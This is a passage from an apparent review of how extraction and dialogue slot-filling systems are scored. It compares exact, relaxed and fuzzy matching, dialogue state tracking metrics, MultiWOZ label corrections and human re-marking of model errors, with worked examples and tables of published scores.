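Gemma leads on shared content and Qwen on everything else at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The two models' scores fall by similar amounts as the threshold rises, so a prompted model doesn't always lose more under a strict rule than a fine-tuned one. None of these thresholds requires an exact match, and an output that reaches 0.60 but not 0.90 shares much of its wording with the gold answer. The experiment therefore can't show how the models compare on correct answers that share little of that wording.

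A rule with several alternative conditions is harder to test this way. *FRaN-X* (2025), a system that finds entities in texts and labels each with a role, accepts a phrase if it meets any of six conditions. These include being an acronym of the gold phrase, sharing at least 67% of its words, or containing it or being contained in it, with a minimum of three characters. Between 15% and 25% of the system's matches count only because of the looser conditions. Like the 737, this count only measures how much the rule adds, though the paper calls the rule essential for fair evaluation. Each added condition is also another way to accept a wrong answer. For example, "Iran" would match "the Iranian opposition" if both had the same role.

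Accepting containment without a minimum similarity is even looser. The Japanese clinical study gives an example in which annotators had marked "superficial dermis" as one tissue, but a fine-tuned model split it into "dermis", a tissue, and "superficial layer", a spatial concept. The study's relaxed rule accepts "dermis", although that answer doesn't specify which part of the skin the doctor meant.

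A loose matching rule can also make models harder to compare by pushing scores close to the maximum. In *Automated Extraction of Key Entities from Non-English Mammography Reports*, a language model's average F1 on Turkish reports was 0.84 under exact matching and 0.99 under relaxed matching, so a better model could gain at most 0.01 under the relaxed rule.

### When the ranking changes

Rankings held in both threshold experiments, but they don't always hold when the alternative is exact match. *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents* compares four language models at finding medical terms, under a strict and a loose criterion:

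| Model | Strict F1 | Loose F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 83.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7 | 81.5 | 14.8 |
| MedGemma | 56.9 | 68.8 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 3 | 47.8 | 75.1 | 27.3 |

MedGemma is 9 points ahead of Qwen under the strict criterion and 6 points behind under the loose one. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either case, so chance is an unlikely explanation. MedGemma returned 3,750 terms and Qwen 4,992. If the loose criterion correctly identifies terms with the right meaning, about 17% of MedGemma's correct terms and about 36% of Qwen's were not in the exact form required. MedGemma misses more terms than Qwen but is more likely to copy a term exactly when it finds one, which is enough to put it ahead under exact match.

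This study also contains a rare outside check on the two criteria. The next step in the pipeline assigned each term a code from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of medical concepts. The average overlap between the coded results and the gold answers was 29.9% for MedGemma and 28.6% for Qwen. The two models were almost equally good for that purpose, and both criteria had exaggerated the difference between them, each in favor of a different model.

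The other reversal is slight. In the Japanese clinical study, a fine-tuned language model with 1.8 billion parameters beat one of the taggers under exact match, 0.780 to 0.764. Under relaxed matching the two effectively tied, with 0.833 for the language model and 0.836 for the tagger.

Two string rules can agree on a ranking and both be wrong, because neither recognises a correct answer in entirely different words. Pall scored twelve models' answers to questions about Indian financial regulation and found no positive correlation between the rankings by string matching and by a model judge. Pall argues that neither ranking is the correct one. The most capable models in these experiments are from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. The gains may not carry over to stronger models, which may follow annotators' conventions better when a prompt explains them.

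### Holding knowledge constant

Rescoring can't distinguish a model that knows the answer but words it differently from one whose wrong answer looks similar. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) instead varied the wording of the training data. They translated a large collection of English documents into Spanish and back, then trained two models with a billion parameters each, one on the original text and the other on the back-translated text. If a test measured only knowledge, the two models should do about equally well on it.

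On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the first model scored 72.3% and the second 70.0%. Each model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability, so a model could lose marks because the right option was in unfamiliar words. Janeiro and colleagues then had another language model write up to five paraphrases of every option and scored each option by its most probable version. With this method, called ParaEval, the models scored 70.4% and 70.3%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, ParaEval moved the first model from 4.4 points ahead to about 1.3 points behind.

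These figures don't carry over to slot filling, where the model writes the value instead of choosing from options. They do support the idea that wording alone can make two systems that have learned the same things score differently. ParaEval also paraphrases both the correct and the wrong options, a safeguard that the extraction experiments lack. When Janeiro and colleagues paraphrased only the correct option, accuracy on ARC-Easy rose by about 8 points, and when they paraphrased only the wrong options, it fell by about 12. The first model's score went down because ParaEval treats both kinds of option the same way.

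Loosening a string rule has no such offsetting effect, because it can only increase the number of accepted outputs. The nearest equivalent in extraction would be to run the looser rule on values known to be wrong, such as the color of a different product or the drug from a different patient's record, and count how many it accepts that exact matching would reject. Neither Han, Yang and colleagues nor Dwivedi and Soni did this.

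Janeiro and colleagues also tested written answers, which are closer to extraction. They kept exact match but added paraphrases to the list of accepted answers. For their smallest models, the gap between English and Spanish fell from 2.2 points to almost nothing on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, and from 6.1 to 4.4 points on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. But they also changed the prompts, replacing instructions without examples with five worked examples in the model's own language. The models therefore wrote new answers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the longer list.

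## Evidence from dialogue slot filling

In dialogue state tracking, a program called a tracker outputs all the slot values the user has stated so far, including any changes, after each message from the user. This set of values is the dialogue state. One mismatch can count against a system many times in a conversation because the system has to keep every value until it makes the booking, whereas each output in the rescoring experiments above counts only once.

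The main metric is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which the whole predicted state equals the gold state. It is record-level exact match, applied after every turn. *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026) still uses it as one of its two main metrics.

### How one mismatch fails four turns

Suppose a customer books a table over five turns and gives one value in each: Friday, the Blue Door, four people, 7 pm and a table outdoors. The tracker gets all five right but writes the restaurant as "The Blue Door", which doesn't match the reference when the scorer compares raw strings. The state matches at turn 1 but fails at turn 2 and at every later turn, because the tracker keeps the same string. Joint goal accuracy is 1/5, or 0.20, even though the booking is usable. If the mismatch had been in the last value, the score would have been 0.80.

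Real trackers show the same pattern. In *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022) ran a tracker called SOM-DST on 999 test conversations from MultiWOZ, a widely used collection of English dialogues about hotels, restaurants, attractions, trains and taxis. The final state didn't match the gold state in 642 of them, and the first mismatch usually came near the beginning of the conversation. The state matched again between the first mismatch and the final turn in only 59 of the 642.

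One reason to score the whole state at every turn is that some trackers predict it from scratch each time and may lose a value they had earlier. *PyTOD* (2025) points out that the system may then ask the user to repeat it. A score based only on new values would miss this loss.

### Metrics that soften the repeated penalty

The oldest alternative is slot accuracy, which scores each slot separately:

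slot accuracy = (T − M − W) / T

Slot accuracy is (T − M − W)/T, where T is the number of slots the system tracks, M is the number of gold values the tracker missed or got wrong, and W is the number of slots it filled that should be empty. MultiWOZ has 30 slots, and most are empty at any given turn, so credit for correctly leaving slots empty keeps the score high. Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022), in *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking*, calculate that a tracker that never outputs anything would score about 81%. *Cross-lingual Intermediate Fine-tuning improves Dialogue State Tracking* (2021) gives an example with 135 slots, where a tracker that gets two of five values wrong still scores 133/135, or 98.5%.

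Kim and colleagues proposed relative slot accuracy, which replaces T with T\*, the number of slots that have a value in the gold state, the tracker's state or both:

relative slot accuracy = (T\* − M − W) / T\*

Dey and colleagues instead modified joint goal accuracy. Their flexible goal accuracy gives a turn 1 if the state matches and 0 if the tracker makes a new mistake at that turn. If the only mistakes are old ones, the turn gets

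1 − e^(−λx)

where x is the number of turns since the last new mistake and λ sets how quickly the metric forgives. With λ = 0 it equals joint goal accuracy, and with a very large λ it ignores old mistakes completely. The table scores the five-turn booking with 30 slots and λ = 0.5.

| Turn | Gold value | Tracker's value | Joint goal accuracy | Slot accuracy | Relative slot accuracy | Flexible goal accuracy |
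|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friday | Friday | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Blue Door | The Blue Door | 0 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 7 pm | 7 pm | 0 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 5 | outdoors | outdoors | 0 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Mean | | | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

All of these metrics count "The Blue Door" as a mismatch, even though it is right. They differ only in how much a mismatch lowers the score, so every score in the table would be the same if the tracker had named a different restaurant.

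Relative slot accuracy and flexible goal accuracy also still depend on when the mismatch happens. If it moves from turn 2 to turn 5, relative slot accuracy rises from 0.74 to 0.96 and flexible goal accuracy from 0.56 to 0.80. Timing can even outweigh the number of correct slots. In a sample dialogue from Aksu and Chen's *Granular Change Accuracy* (2024), one tracker gets five of seven slots right and another gets only one, yet joint goal accuracy and both newer metrics score the second tracker higher. Aksu and Chen's metric counts each value once, at the turn where it changes. It combines precision and recall for the values with precision and recall for identifying which slots to fill, and gives the values nine times the weight. On this metric, the five-turn booking scores 0.82 regardless of when the mismatch happens.

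The choice of metric can change which tracker looks best. Of the ten trackers Kim and colleagues tested, TripPy ranked first by joint goal accuracy and eighth by relative slot accuracy. Slot accuracy differed by only 1.1 points between the best and worst of the ten. Dey and colleagues found that the trackers TRADE and Hi-DST differed by 0.3 points in joint goal accuracy but by 6.5 points in flexible goal accuracy, because Hi-DST handled the new information correctly at 80% of turns and TRADE at 72%.

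It is less clear which metric is closest to what users want. Dey and colleagues asked eleven people whether they were satisfied with SOM-DST's tracking in 100 conversations. Their answers correlated at 0.33 with joint goal accuracy and 0.37 with the flexible version. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

### Correcting the MultiWOZ labels

The gold state can also be wrong, and joint goal accuracy then counts a correct prediction as an error on every turn that contains the bad label. In MultiWOZ 2.1, for example, a user asks for Portuguese food but the gold value is "Portugese", so a tracker that spells the word correctly fails the turn.

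Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021), in *MultiWOZ 2.4*, corrected the validation and test labels by hand and left the training labels alone. They changed only 2.1% of the slot values, but these were spread over 41% of the turns. They then tested eight existing trackers against the old and new labels:

| Tracker | Joint goal accuracy, 2.1 labels | 2.4 labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 56.4 | 73.6 | 17.3 |
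| TripPy | 55.2 | 64.8 | 9.6 |
| SAVN | 54.9 | 60.6 | 5.7 |
| SimpleTOD | 51.8 | 57.2 | 5.4 |
| SOM-DST | 51.2 | 66.8 | 15.5 |
| SUMBT | 49.0 | 61.9 | 12.9 |
| PIN | 48.4 | 58.9 | 10.5 |
| TRADE | 45.6 | 55.1 | 9.5 |

The trackers' designs and training labels were the same in both columns, yet SOM-DST rose from fifth to second and SimpleTOD fell from fourth to seventh. STAR's slot accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, while its joint goal accuracy rose by 17.3.

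Most of this gain probably came from the most common corrections, which added values that annotators had missed and removed values that nobody had mentioned. Differences in wording, such as "concert hall" and "concerthall", made up a small share of the corrections, but they may have affected some trackers more than others. SAVN already had a step for reconciling variants, and Ye and colleagues think this is why it gained so little.

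Ye and colleagues handled variants by choosing the most frequent form, so a tracker that writes "the Peking restaurant" can still be marked wrong if the gold value is "Peking restaurant". They decided against accepting several values for a slot, as the earlier MultiWOZ 2.2 had, because no list is complete and some short forms are ambiguous. For example, "Peking" could mean the restaurant or Peking University. The 2.2 labels had raised SUMBT's score by only 0.7 points over the 2.1 labels, and TRADE's by 1.0.

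Correcting labels doesn't always raise scores. TRADE scored 3 points lower on MultiWOZ 2.1 than on 2.0. With the labels of *MultiWOZ 2.3* (2020), eight trackers gained between 0.6 and 9.2 points over 2.1, and SUMBT overtook DSTQA, which had been 2 points ahead.

Published scores may not be comparable even when they use the same version of the labels. TripPy's joint goal accuracy on MultiWOZ 2.1 is 53.3% in Dey and colleagues' paper, 55.2% in Ye and colleagues' and 61.3% in Kim and colleagues'. Ye and colleagues observe that several trackers come with their own fixes for the data, which makes comparisons unfair. TripPy, for example, has a table of equivalent values. Differences in whether researchers apply that table may explain part of the spread, though differences in training could also contribute.

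### Fuzzy matching in Schema-Guided Dialogue

Schema-Guided Dialogue, another large benchmark, does give partial credit for wording. Its schemas divide slots into two kinds. Some have a short list of permitted values, such as a number of travellers from 1 to 5, and others accept free text, such as a restaurant's name. The scoring script from Google Research requires equality for the first kind, ignoring case. For free text, it computes a similarity between 0 and 1:

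1. Put both strings in lower case, drop the punctuation and sort the words alphabetically.
2. Compute the similarity with the same formula as in the soft matching for GPT-4, 2 × matching characters / total characters.
3. If the gold state lists several accepted values, keep the highest result.

A turn's joint score is the product of all its slot scores. If "The Blue Door" scores 0.82 and the other slots score 1, the turn gets 0.82 instead of 0, and the five-turn booking averages 0.86.

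Like token F1, this rule ignores word order, and it shares the weaknesses of other character-based measures:

| Gold value | Tracker's value | Similarity | Effect on the booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Door | The Blue Door | 0.82 | none |
| 7 pm | 19:00 | 0.22 | none |
| Blue Door | Blue Floor | 0.84 | wrong restaurant |
| 7 pm | 8 pm | 0.75 | an hour late |
| 12 March | 13 March | 0.88 | wrong day |

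A fuzzy score of this kind ranked the entries in *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019), where one team reached 0.865. The challenge called it joint goal accuracy, so two different rules now have the same name. *Are LLMs All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?* (2023), an early test of language models, also reports joint goal accuracy with fuzzy matching, so that capitalization and small typos don't affect the result. Google's script has a setting that requires exact matches instead, so researchers could report both scores from the same outputs.

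### Grading misheard values in speech

A voice assistant can also produce the wrong string because it misrecognizes a name, even when it interprets the request correctly. *SLURP* (Bastianelli, Vanzo and colleagues, 2020), a set of about 72,000 recordings of people talking to a home assistant, addresses this with a metric called SLU-F1. Each output with the right slot name counts as one true positive, whatever its value. The scorer then measures the distance d between the output and the gold value, and adds d to both the false positives and the false negatives. An unpaired output counts as a full false positive, and an unpaired gold value counts as a full false negative.

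In the paper's example, a user asks for a calendar entry for "brunch on Saturday morning with Aaronson". The system hears "Aron's son" and labels "morning" as a date instead of a time of day. Two of the four values are exactly right, so ordinary F1 is 0.50. If d is the edit distance divided by the length of the longer string, the name has a d of 4/10. That gives three hits, 1.4 false positives and 1.4 false negatives:

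F1 = 2 × 3 / (2 × 3 + 1.4 + 1.4) = 0.68

This character-based version is called Char-F1. A second version, Word-F1, measures d by the share of words that are wrong, so "pizzas" for "pizza" counts as entirely wrong. SLU-F1 adds the counts from both versions and computes one F1 from the totals.

Because Char-F1 counts a correct slot name as a hit, it can score a wrong value higher than an omission. If the system had returned a completely unrelated name, d would be 1 and Char-F1 would be 0.60, compared with 0.57 if it had left the person out. In general, a wrong value for a real slot raises Char-F1 whenever the current score is below two thirds, even if the value has nothing in common with the right one. Ordinary F1 has the opposite problem, since it penalises a near miss more than an omission.

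Bastianelli and colleagues scored six combinations of speech recogniser and tagger. SLU-F1 was 6.7 to 8.0 points higher than ordinary F1 and ranked the six in the same order. They found that errors with a character distance of up to 0.2 were mostly negligible slips, such as "Sara" for "Sarah", while those between 0.5 and 0.8 mostly came from marking the wrong stretch of text. But if the user's contacts include both a Sara and a Sarah, a slip like this sends a message to the wrong person.

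### Evidence from language models

Rana, Hacioglu and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Slot Filling in the Age of LLMs for Dialogue Systems*, extracted slots from call-centre conversations. They considered exact match inadequate for generated answers and used lenient matching, which credits partly correct or incomplete values. Lenient matching still failed when a model rewrote a date or an email address, so they converted both the output and the gold value to a standard written form before scoring.

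Rana and colleagues give the example of a booking with the gold values "7:00 PM", "2 people" and "Joe's Pizza & Italian Restaurant". One model answers "7 PM", "two" and "joes pizza", and another answers "19:00", "couple" and "Joe's Italian Restaurant". Both score 0 out of 3 under strict matching and 3 out of 3 under lenient matching. The scoring used for the paper's results is less generous than in this example because it omits semantic similarity, the step that would match "couple" with "2 people". They believe their scores still understate performance, because small-scale human checks were more favourable.

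Even under lenient matching, the prompted models did poorly. Llama 3 8B averaged an F1 of 0.52 on three test sets, and fine-tuning raised this to 0.77. Format differences that lenient matching allows can't explain that gap. However, all the reported scores use lenient matching, so the study doesn't show how much lower each model would have scored under exact match.

Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view in *clembench*. In one of their games, a language model plays a customer and reveals slot values when asked. The scorer accepted an answer only if it contained the gold string. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that a less literal check would have raised slot-filling accuracy. In one case, a model had corrected the misspelled gold value "zucchinni". In another, a model had answered "playing the piano" when the gold value was "playing piano".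 The possible gain for the best models was small, since GPT-4 already had perfect accuracy in three of the five settings and Claude averaged above 95% in all five. These models are also more than three years old.

Another approach is to restrict what the model may return. Bhargav, Neelam and colleagues (2024), in *An Approach to Build Zero-Shot Slot-Filling System for Industry-Grade Conversational Assistants*, processed the outputs of their fine-tuned models so that every free-text value was a span of the conversation and every other value came from the permitted list. This makes the model something like a tagger, and most slot types then scored above 0.90. The lowest scores, between 0.85 and 0.87 for all three models, were on long values such as a reason for cancelling an order. Some of these errors may be boundary differences.

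### Where a lenient score hides a failed booking

Bhargav and colleagues describe slots as the parameters of a function that the assistant calls, for example to reserve a table or transfer money. A wrong argument makes the call either fail or, worse, succeed with the wrong booking.

The fuzzy rule in Schema-Guided Dialogue can hide errors that make every booking fail. Suppose a tracker gets every slot right except the time, which it always puts an hour late, with "8 pm" for "7 pm". Each finished booking gets a joint score of 0.75, even though every customer would arrive at the wrong time. Exact match gives 0, which is the share of bookings that would work. If another tracker always writes "19:00" and the gold state lists only "7 pm", it scores 0.22 under the fuzzy rule, although all its bookings could succeed. Normalising the times and then requiring equality solves both problems.

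Names are harder to score because the two answers that Rana and colleagues accept for Joe's could be different businesses in the same city, and comparing strings alone can't rule that out. A safer test would look up both the output and the gold value in the restaurant database and check that they lead to the same entry. That would accept "The Blue Door" and reject "Blue Floor", provided the database search isn't too fuzzy.

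Leniency over time carries a similar risk, because flexible goal accuracy penalizes an old mistake less with each turn, while a system often books at the end of the conversation, when every value must be right. In the five-turn example, a tracker with the wrong restaurant would score 0.78 at the final turn, just before the system books it. Dey and colleagues suggest stricter settings for trains and taxis than for questions about attractions or restaurants, and report their results for several values of λ.

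Exact match can hide failures too. In one example from Bhargav and colleagues, the gold date for a salon appointment is "the 1st", copied from the user's message. A model that returns "the 1st" is scored as fully correct, but a booking program still needs the month. *PyTOD* warns that scores computed turn by turn often fail to reflect whether a system can satisfy a user's goals. *Are LLMs All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?* therefore uses the success rate of whole dialogues as its main overall measure. On MultiWOZ, this is the share of conversations in which the user achieves their goal.

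## What people find when they re-mark the failures

Rescoring can't show which rejected outputs were right, so some researchers have had people check them against the source text. In the best-documented case, human readers judged half of a language model's apparent false positives to be correct, and they also accepted some answers that look wrong.

### Inexact answers in the TAC contests

The Text Analysis Conference (TAC), organised by the US standards institute NIST, ran slot-filling contests from 2009. By 2014, a system received the name of a person or organisation and searched about two million news articles, web pages and forum posts for details such as its spouse, employer or founding date. Nobody could read them all to write a complete set of gold answers. According to the task description (TAC, 2014), the organisers instead pooled the answers from all the systems, added some that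 people had found by hand, and asked assessors to judge them.

The assessors marked each answer as correct, wrong, inexact or redundant. *TAC KBP 2014 Assessment* (Ellis, 2014) defines an inexact answer as one that fits the slot and has support in the document, but is incomplete, includes extra text or isn't the most informative name in the document.

| Slot | Names in the document | System's answer | Verdict |
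|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | Barack Hussein Obama, Obama | Obama | inexact |
| Sibling | Emily Smith, Emily | Emily | inexact |
| Sibling | Emily | Emily | correct |
| Founder | Microsoft Founder Bill Gates, Gates | Microsoft Founder Bill Gates | inexact |
| Employer | the A's, Oakland | Oakland | inexact |

An inexact answer earned no credit and lowered precision as much as a wrong one. The scorers of the third Message Understanding Conference had given half credit in similar cases.

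Assessors were more lenient about wording, accepting articles, titles such as "Rev.", and either "five thousand" or "5000". In the restaurant booking, "The Blue Door" and "4" would both have passed, while "Blue" would have been inexact. But correct and inexact answers were hard to tell apart. The guidelines accept "coach Joe Gibbs" and "the singer-songwriter Hank Williams" but mark "Microsoft Founder Bill Gates" as inexact. The rules also changed over time. *TAC KBP Slot Filling Assessment* (Ellis, 2012) has the same definition of "inexact" but accepts only "American" as the origin of someone "American-born", whereas the 2014 version also accepts "America".

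A true answer could still be wrong. If a document mentioned only "Bill Clinton", assessors had to reject "William J. Clinton", because they could not use outside knowledge to justify an answer. They also grouped correct answers that named the same thing and gave credit for only one per group. A system that returned both "Bill Clinton" and "William Jefferson Clinton" for the same slot therefore lost precision on the second, redundant answer. (Assessors also used "redundant" for facts already in Wikipedia, but the official 2014 score counted those as correct.)

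Judging answers this way avoids most problems with wording, but only for answers that somebody submitted. A system built later may return a correct string that no assessor has seen.

### Half of GPT-3's false positives

In *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2023) gave GPT-3 a dozen worked examples and asked it to list relations, such as a drug and the side effect it caused. They then hired nine workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to check the apparent errors.

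For a false positive, workers read the text and decided whether the relation could reasonably be derived from it. For a false negative, they decided whether the gold relation could be inferred from everything the model had returned. Three workers judged each case, and the researchers overturned the original marking only if all three said yes.

| Data | Model | False positives overturned | False negatives overturned |
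|---|---|---|---|
| Drug side effects | GPT-3 | 108 of 209 (52%) | 136 of 417 (33%) |
| News (CoNLL04) | GPT-3 | 92 of 183 (50%) | 56 of 152 (37%) |
| New York Times | Flan-T5, fine-tuned | 37% | 23% |

Flan-T5, a much smaller model, was trained on the New York Times data's annotations, but workers still judged more than a third of its supposed false positives to be correct.

With these corrections, GPT-3 reached an F1 of 76.5 on the CoNLL04 news data, just above the 75.4 scored by REBEL, the best earlier trained system. On the side-effects data, GPT-3 scored 82.7 and REBEL scored 82.2. The counts and corrected scores for the news data imply that GPT-3's F1 under exact match was roughly 58, about 17 points below REBEL's.

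The comparison favours the language model, as it did with the soft matching for GPT-4, because Wadhwa and colleagues took REBEL's exact-match scores from earlier work and didn't re-mark its failures. GPT-3 was much closer to the trained systems than its exact-match scores indicated, but it may not have caught up with them. On the New York Times data, which has 24 relation types, GPT-3 scored 61.8 against REBEL's 92.0, though workers did not re-mark its answers there.

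Some of the overturned cases are also doubtful. Workers accepted that Jack Ruby "shot" Oswald as equivalent to the gold relation "killed", although a person can be shot and survive. They also accepted a relation that makes Turkey an administrative division of a country called Europe, based on a sentence about people in Turkey who had lost hope of "joining Europe".

The researchers made a similar mistake. The gold data listed Vernon Walters, a US ambassador, as living in the United States, and they marked this wrong, reasoning that an ambassador must live abroad. But Walters was then ambassador to the United Nations, in New York. TAC's ban on outside knowledge would have prevented this error.

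### Manual scores in science and medicine

Annotators can write the same value from a scientific text in many ways. Dagdelen, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Structured information extraction from scientific text with large language models*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to turn abstracts about materials into records with fields such as formula, name and application. An expert re-marked the outputs for a random tenth of the abstracts, accepting a value if it had the same core information as the annotation and belonged to the right material.

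| Field | Exact-match F1 | Manual F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Application | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Structure or phase | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Description | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Acronym | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Much of the gap comes from wording. If a text says that palladium ions "were intercalated into" silica, the annotator might write "Pd-intercalated" and the model "intercalated with Pd ions". Dagdelen and colleagues call the choice between such strings arbitrary. In another task, where annotators copied phrases verbatim from the text, the same kind of model had an exact-match F1 of 0.73.

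The two columns don't measure quite the same thing, though. The paper's "exact match" score counts links between single words, so "Bi2Te3 film sample" gets credit for two of the three words in "Bi2Te3 thin film", while the manual score counts whole values. The exact-match figures are also averages over five test sets, while the manual figures come from one. The expert also accepted some values in the wrong field, such as "thermoplastic elastomer" as either an application or a description, but a program that looks up applications would miss it under "description".

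Manual marking also shows which errors remain when differences in wording are ignored. Most of the descriptions the model returned were right (precision 0.91), but it left out many (recall 0.58), and no scoring rule can give credit for missing values.

Newer studies use their experts in different ways. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* tests four models on 91 articles, using gold answers that reviewers revised specifically for exact matching. Those answers can be reused to test the next model. *Automating data extraction in meta-research* describes a manual check of every value that models extracted from 43 psychology papers, including those that looked right. A partly true answer counts as wrong if something critical is missing.

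*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* returns to half credit, giving 0.5 points for minor deviations. But the models received only the names of the 80 studies, so the test mainly measures how well they find or remember facts, not how well they read them from a given text.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Scientific Information Extraction*, Schneider, Maitra and colleagues (2026) had experts mark compliance with instructions, completeness and correctness separately. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 1.00 for correctness but 0.60 for compliance, partly because it omitted a column the prompt asked for. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.87 for correctness and 1.00 for compliance. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference. The test used only one paper, which is too little to tell which model is better, and the study reports no exact-match score for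 comparison.

### Where exact match agreed better with people

Research on keyphrases, short phrases that sum up an article, offers some evidence in favour of exact match. In *A Review of Keyphrase Extraction*, Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas (2019) had two programs propose ten keyphrases for each of 50 computer science articles. Both researchers judged every phrase and counted it as right only if they agreed it was relevant to the article.

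They compared the resulting F1 scores with scores from exact match and from a partial match, which pools the words of all the gold phrases and counts how many appear in the output. The typical error in this table is the square root of the mean squared difference from the manual score.

| Program | Correlation with manual score: exact | Partial | Typical error: exact | Partial | Average of the two |
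|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KP-Miner | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| MultipartiteRank | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Partial matching gave scores closer to those from manual marking, but exact match was a better guide to which articles a program had done well on. Partial matching raises scores, but it also rewards irrelevant phrases that share words with the gold ones. Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas recommend averaging the two scores, which gave the smallest error.

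This evidence has limits. The correlations are across articles, not systems, so they don't directly show which rule would rank systems better. Pooling words is also a crude form of partial credit. Choosing keyphrases is more subjective than identifying a slot value such as a departure city.

*KPEval* (Wu, Yin and Chang, 2023), a later and larger check, found mixed results for partial credit. Three annotators rated how close in meaning five systems' phrases were to the gold phrases in 100 documents. Accepting substrings agreed with their ratings slightly better than exact match did, but two other relaxed string rules did worse. Comparing embeddings of whole phrases did clearly better, provided the embedding model suited the task. With SpanBERT, a general-purpose model, the resulting rankings agreed with the annotators' less than exact match did.

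People may also disagree about what deserves partial credit. *Meaning in Order, Order in Meaning* (Venturini and Kinkel, 2026) cites a 2009 experiment by Zesch and Gurevych in which annotators judged whether partial matches were meaningful. Agreement was low, especially when one phrase contained the other.

### What kind of failure people overturn

The overturned cases fall into roughly four kinds, and partial credit helps with only some of them. The table shows scores on two of the measures defined earlier for examples from these studies and guidelines.

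| Kind | Gold answer | Output | Token F1 | Edit similarity with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | silicon | silcion | 0 | 0.71 |
| Wording | Li-ion | Lithium ion | 0 | 0 |
| Extent | Emily Smith | Emily | 0.67 | 0 |
| Extent | Bill Gates | Microsoft Founder Bill Gates | 0.67 | 0 |
| Coreference | the A's | Oakland | 0 | 0 |
| Valid but unannotated | (none) | Chicago is located in Illinois | 0 | 0 |

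Partial credit can compensate for differences in wording and extent, but only if the strings overlap and the measure suits the difference. Edit similarity works for the misspelling, and token F1 for the extra words. Neither works for "Lithium ion", which needs a normaliser or a list of accepted forms.

Coreference means that two expressions refer to the same thing, such as "Oakland" and "the A's" in an article about baseball. A scorer can accept both only if the gold answer lists every name the document uses for that thing, much as TAC's assessors grouped equivalent answers.

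When annotators leave out a valid answer, a similarity measure has nothing to compare the output with, so only more complete gold answers can help. In one of Wadhwa and colleagues' examples, the gold answer for a sentence about the governor of Illinois includes only that he lives there. GPT-3 returned that he works for Illinois and that Chicago is located in Illinois, and both counted as false positives.

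Cases like this seem to be common. A reworded relation normally counts as both a false positive and a false negative, but on the CoNLL04 data, workers overturned 92 false positives and only 56 false negatives. A few dozen of the 92 were therefore probably relations that the annotators had never marked. Missed annotations may also explain some of the "unannotated spans" that Han, Yang and colleagues found in their audit of GPT-4's errors.

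A keyphrase extractor can score much higher when the set of gold answers is more complete. On one dataset, KP-Miner's exact-match F1 was 0.19 against the phrases authors had chosen for their own articles. Adding phrases chosen by readers to the gold set raised it to 0.27, with no change to the program.

Sometimes the gold answer is wrong. In one example from the New York Times data, the gold answer was that Lower Manhattan contains New York City, and Flan-T5 lost a mark for answering that New York City contains Lower Manhattan. Restricting a model to a fixed list of relations can also push it into real errors. *GenRES* (2024) describes a model that, given such a list, linked Peter Munk to Toronto as "place founded", which the text did not support.

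### Small samples and one-sided checks

Re-marking is slow, so samples are usually small. In the materials study, only 52 abstracts in the whole dataset had an acronym, and a random tenth would include about five of them. The manual F1 of 0.50 for acronyms therefore depends on those few cases and one expert's opinion.

Annotators who see the model's answer may also accept it too easily. Asking whether a relation can "reasonably" be derived from a text encourages them to say yes, and they may accept that Turkey is part of a country called Europe even if they would never have thought of it themselves. Wadhwa and colleagues required all three workers to agree and report high agreement overall (a kappa of 0.83), but annotators can all make the same mistake. Mixing in answers known to be wrong would show how often annotators accept them.

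Checking only the failures creates another bias. Like a looser string rule, it can raise a score but never lower it. In the earlier formula for exact match, c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × g, perfect re-marking reduces v (the correct answers lost to wording) to zero. It leaves the true accuracy c and the rate of lucky matches g unchanged:

re-marked score = c + (1 − c) × g

In the earlier example, with c at 0.80 and g at 0.20, exact match gave the correct score of 0.80. Re-marking the failures raises it to 0.84, or to 0.86 if annotators also accept a tenth of the real errors they see. Also reading a random sample of the answers that exact match accepted would expose the lucky matches.

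Wadhwa and colleagues later had people judge the models' outputs for 200 new Reuters headlines, with no gold answers to compare against. GPT-3's precision was 62%, down from a corrected 78% on CoNLL04, and their best version of Flan-T5 fell from 81% to 75%. The researchers could not tell whether the headlines were harder or the models had already seen the older benchmark in training. Some of the drop may also come from the marking, since nobody had re-checked the CoNLL04 answers that matched the gold ones.

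## Language models as judges of extracted answers

Reading every rejected answer takes people a long time, and they have to start again with each new system. A language model can do this instead: it is given the source text, the gold answers and the system's outputs, and labels each output right or wrong. Because it can use the context, it may accept "Oakland" for "the A's" while rejecting "Blue Floor" for "Blue Door", but it can also make mistakes that no string rule would make.

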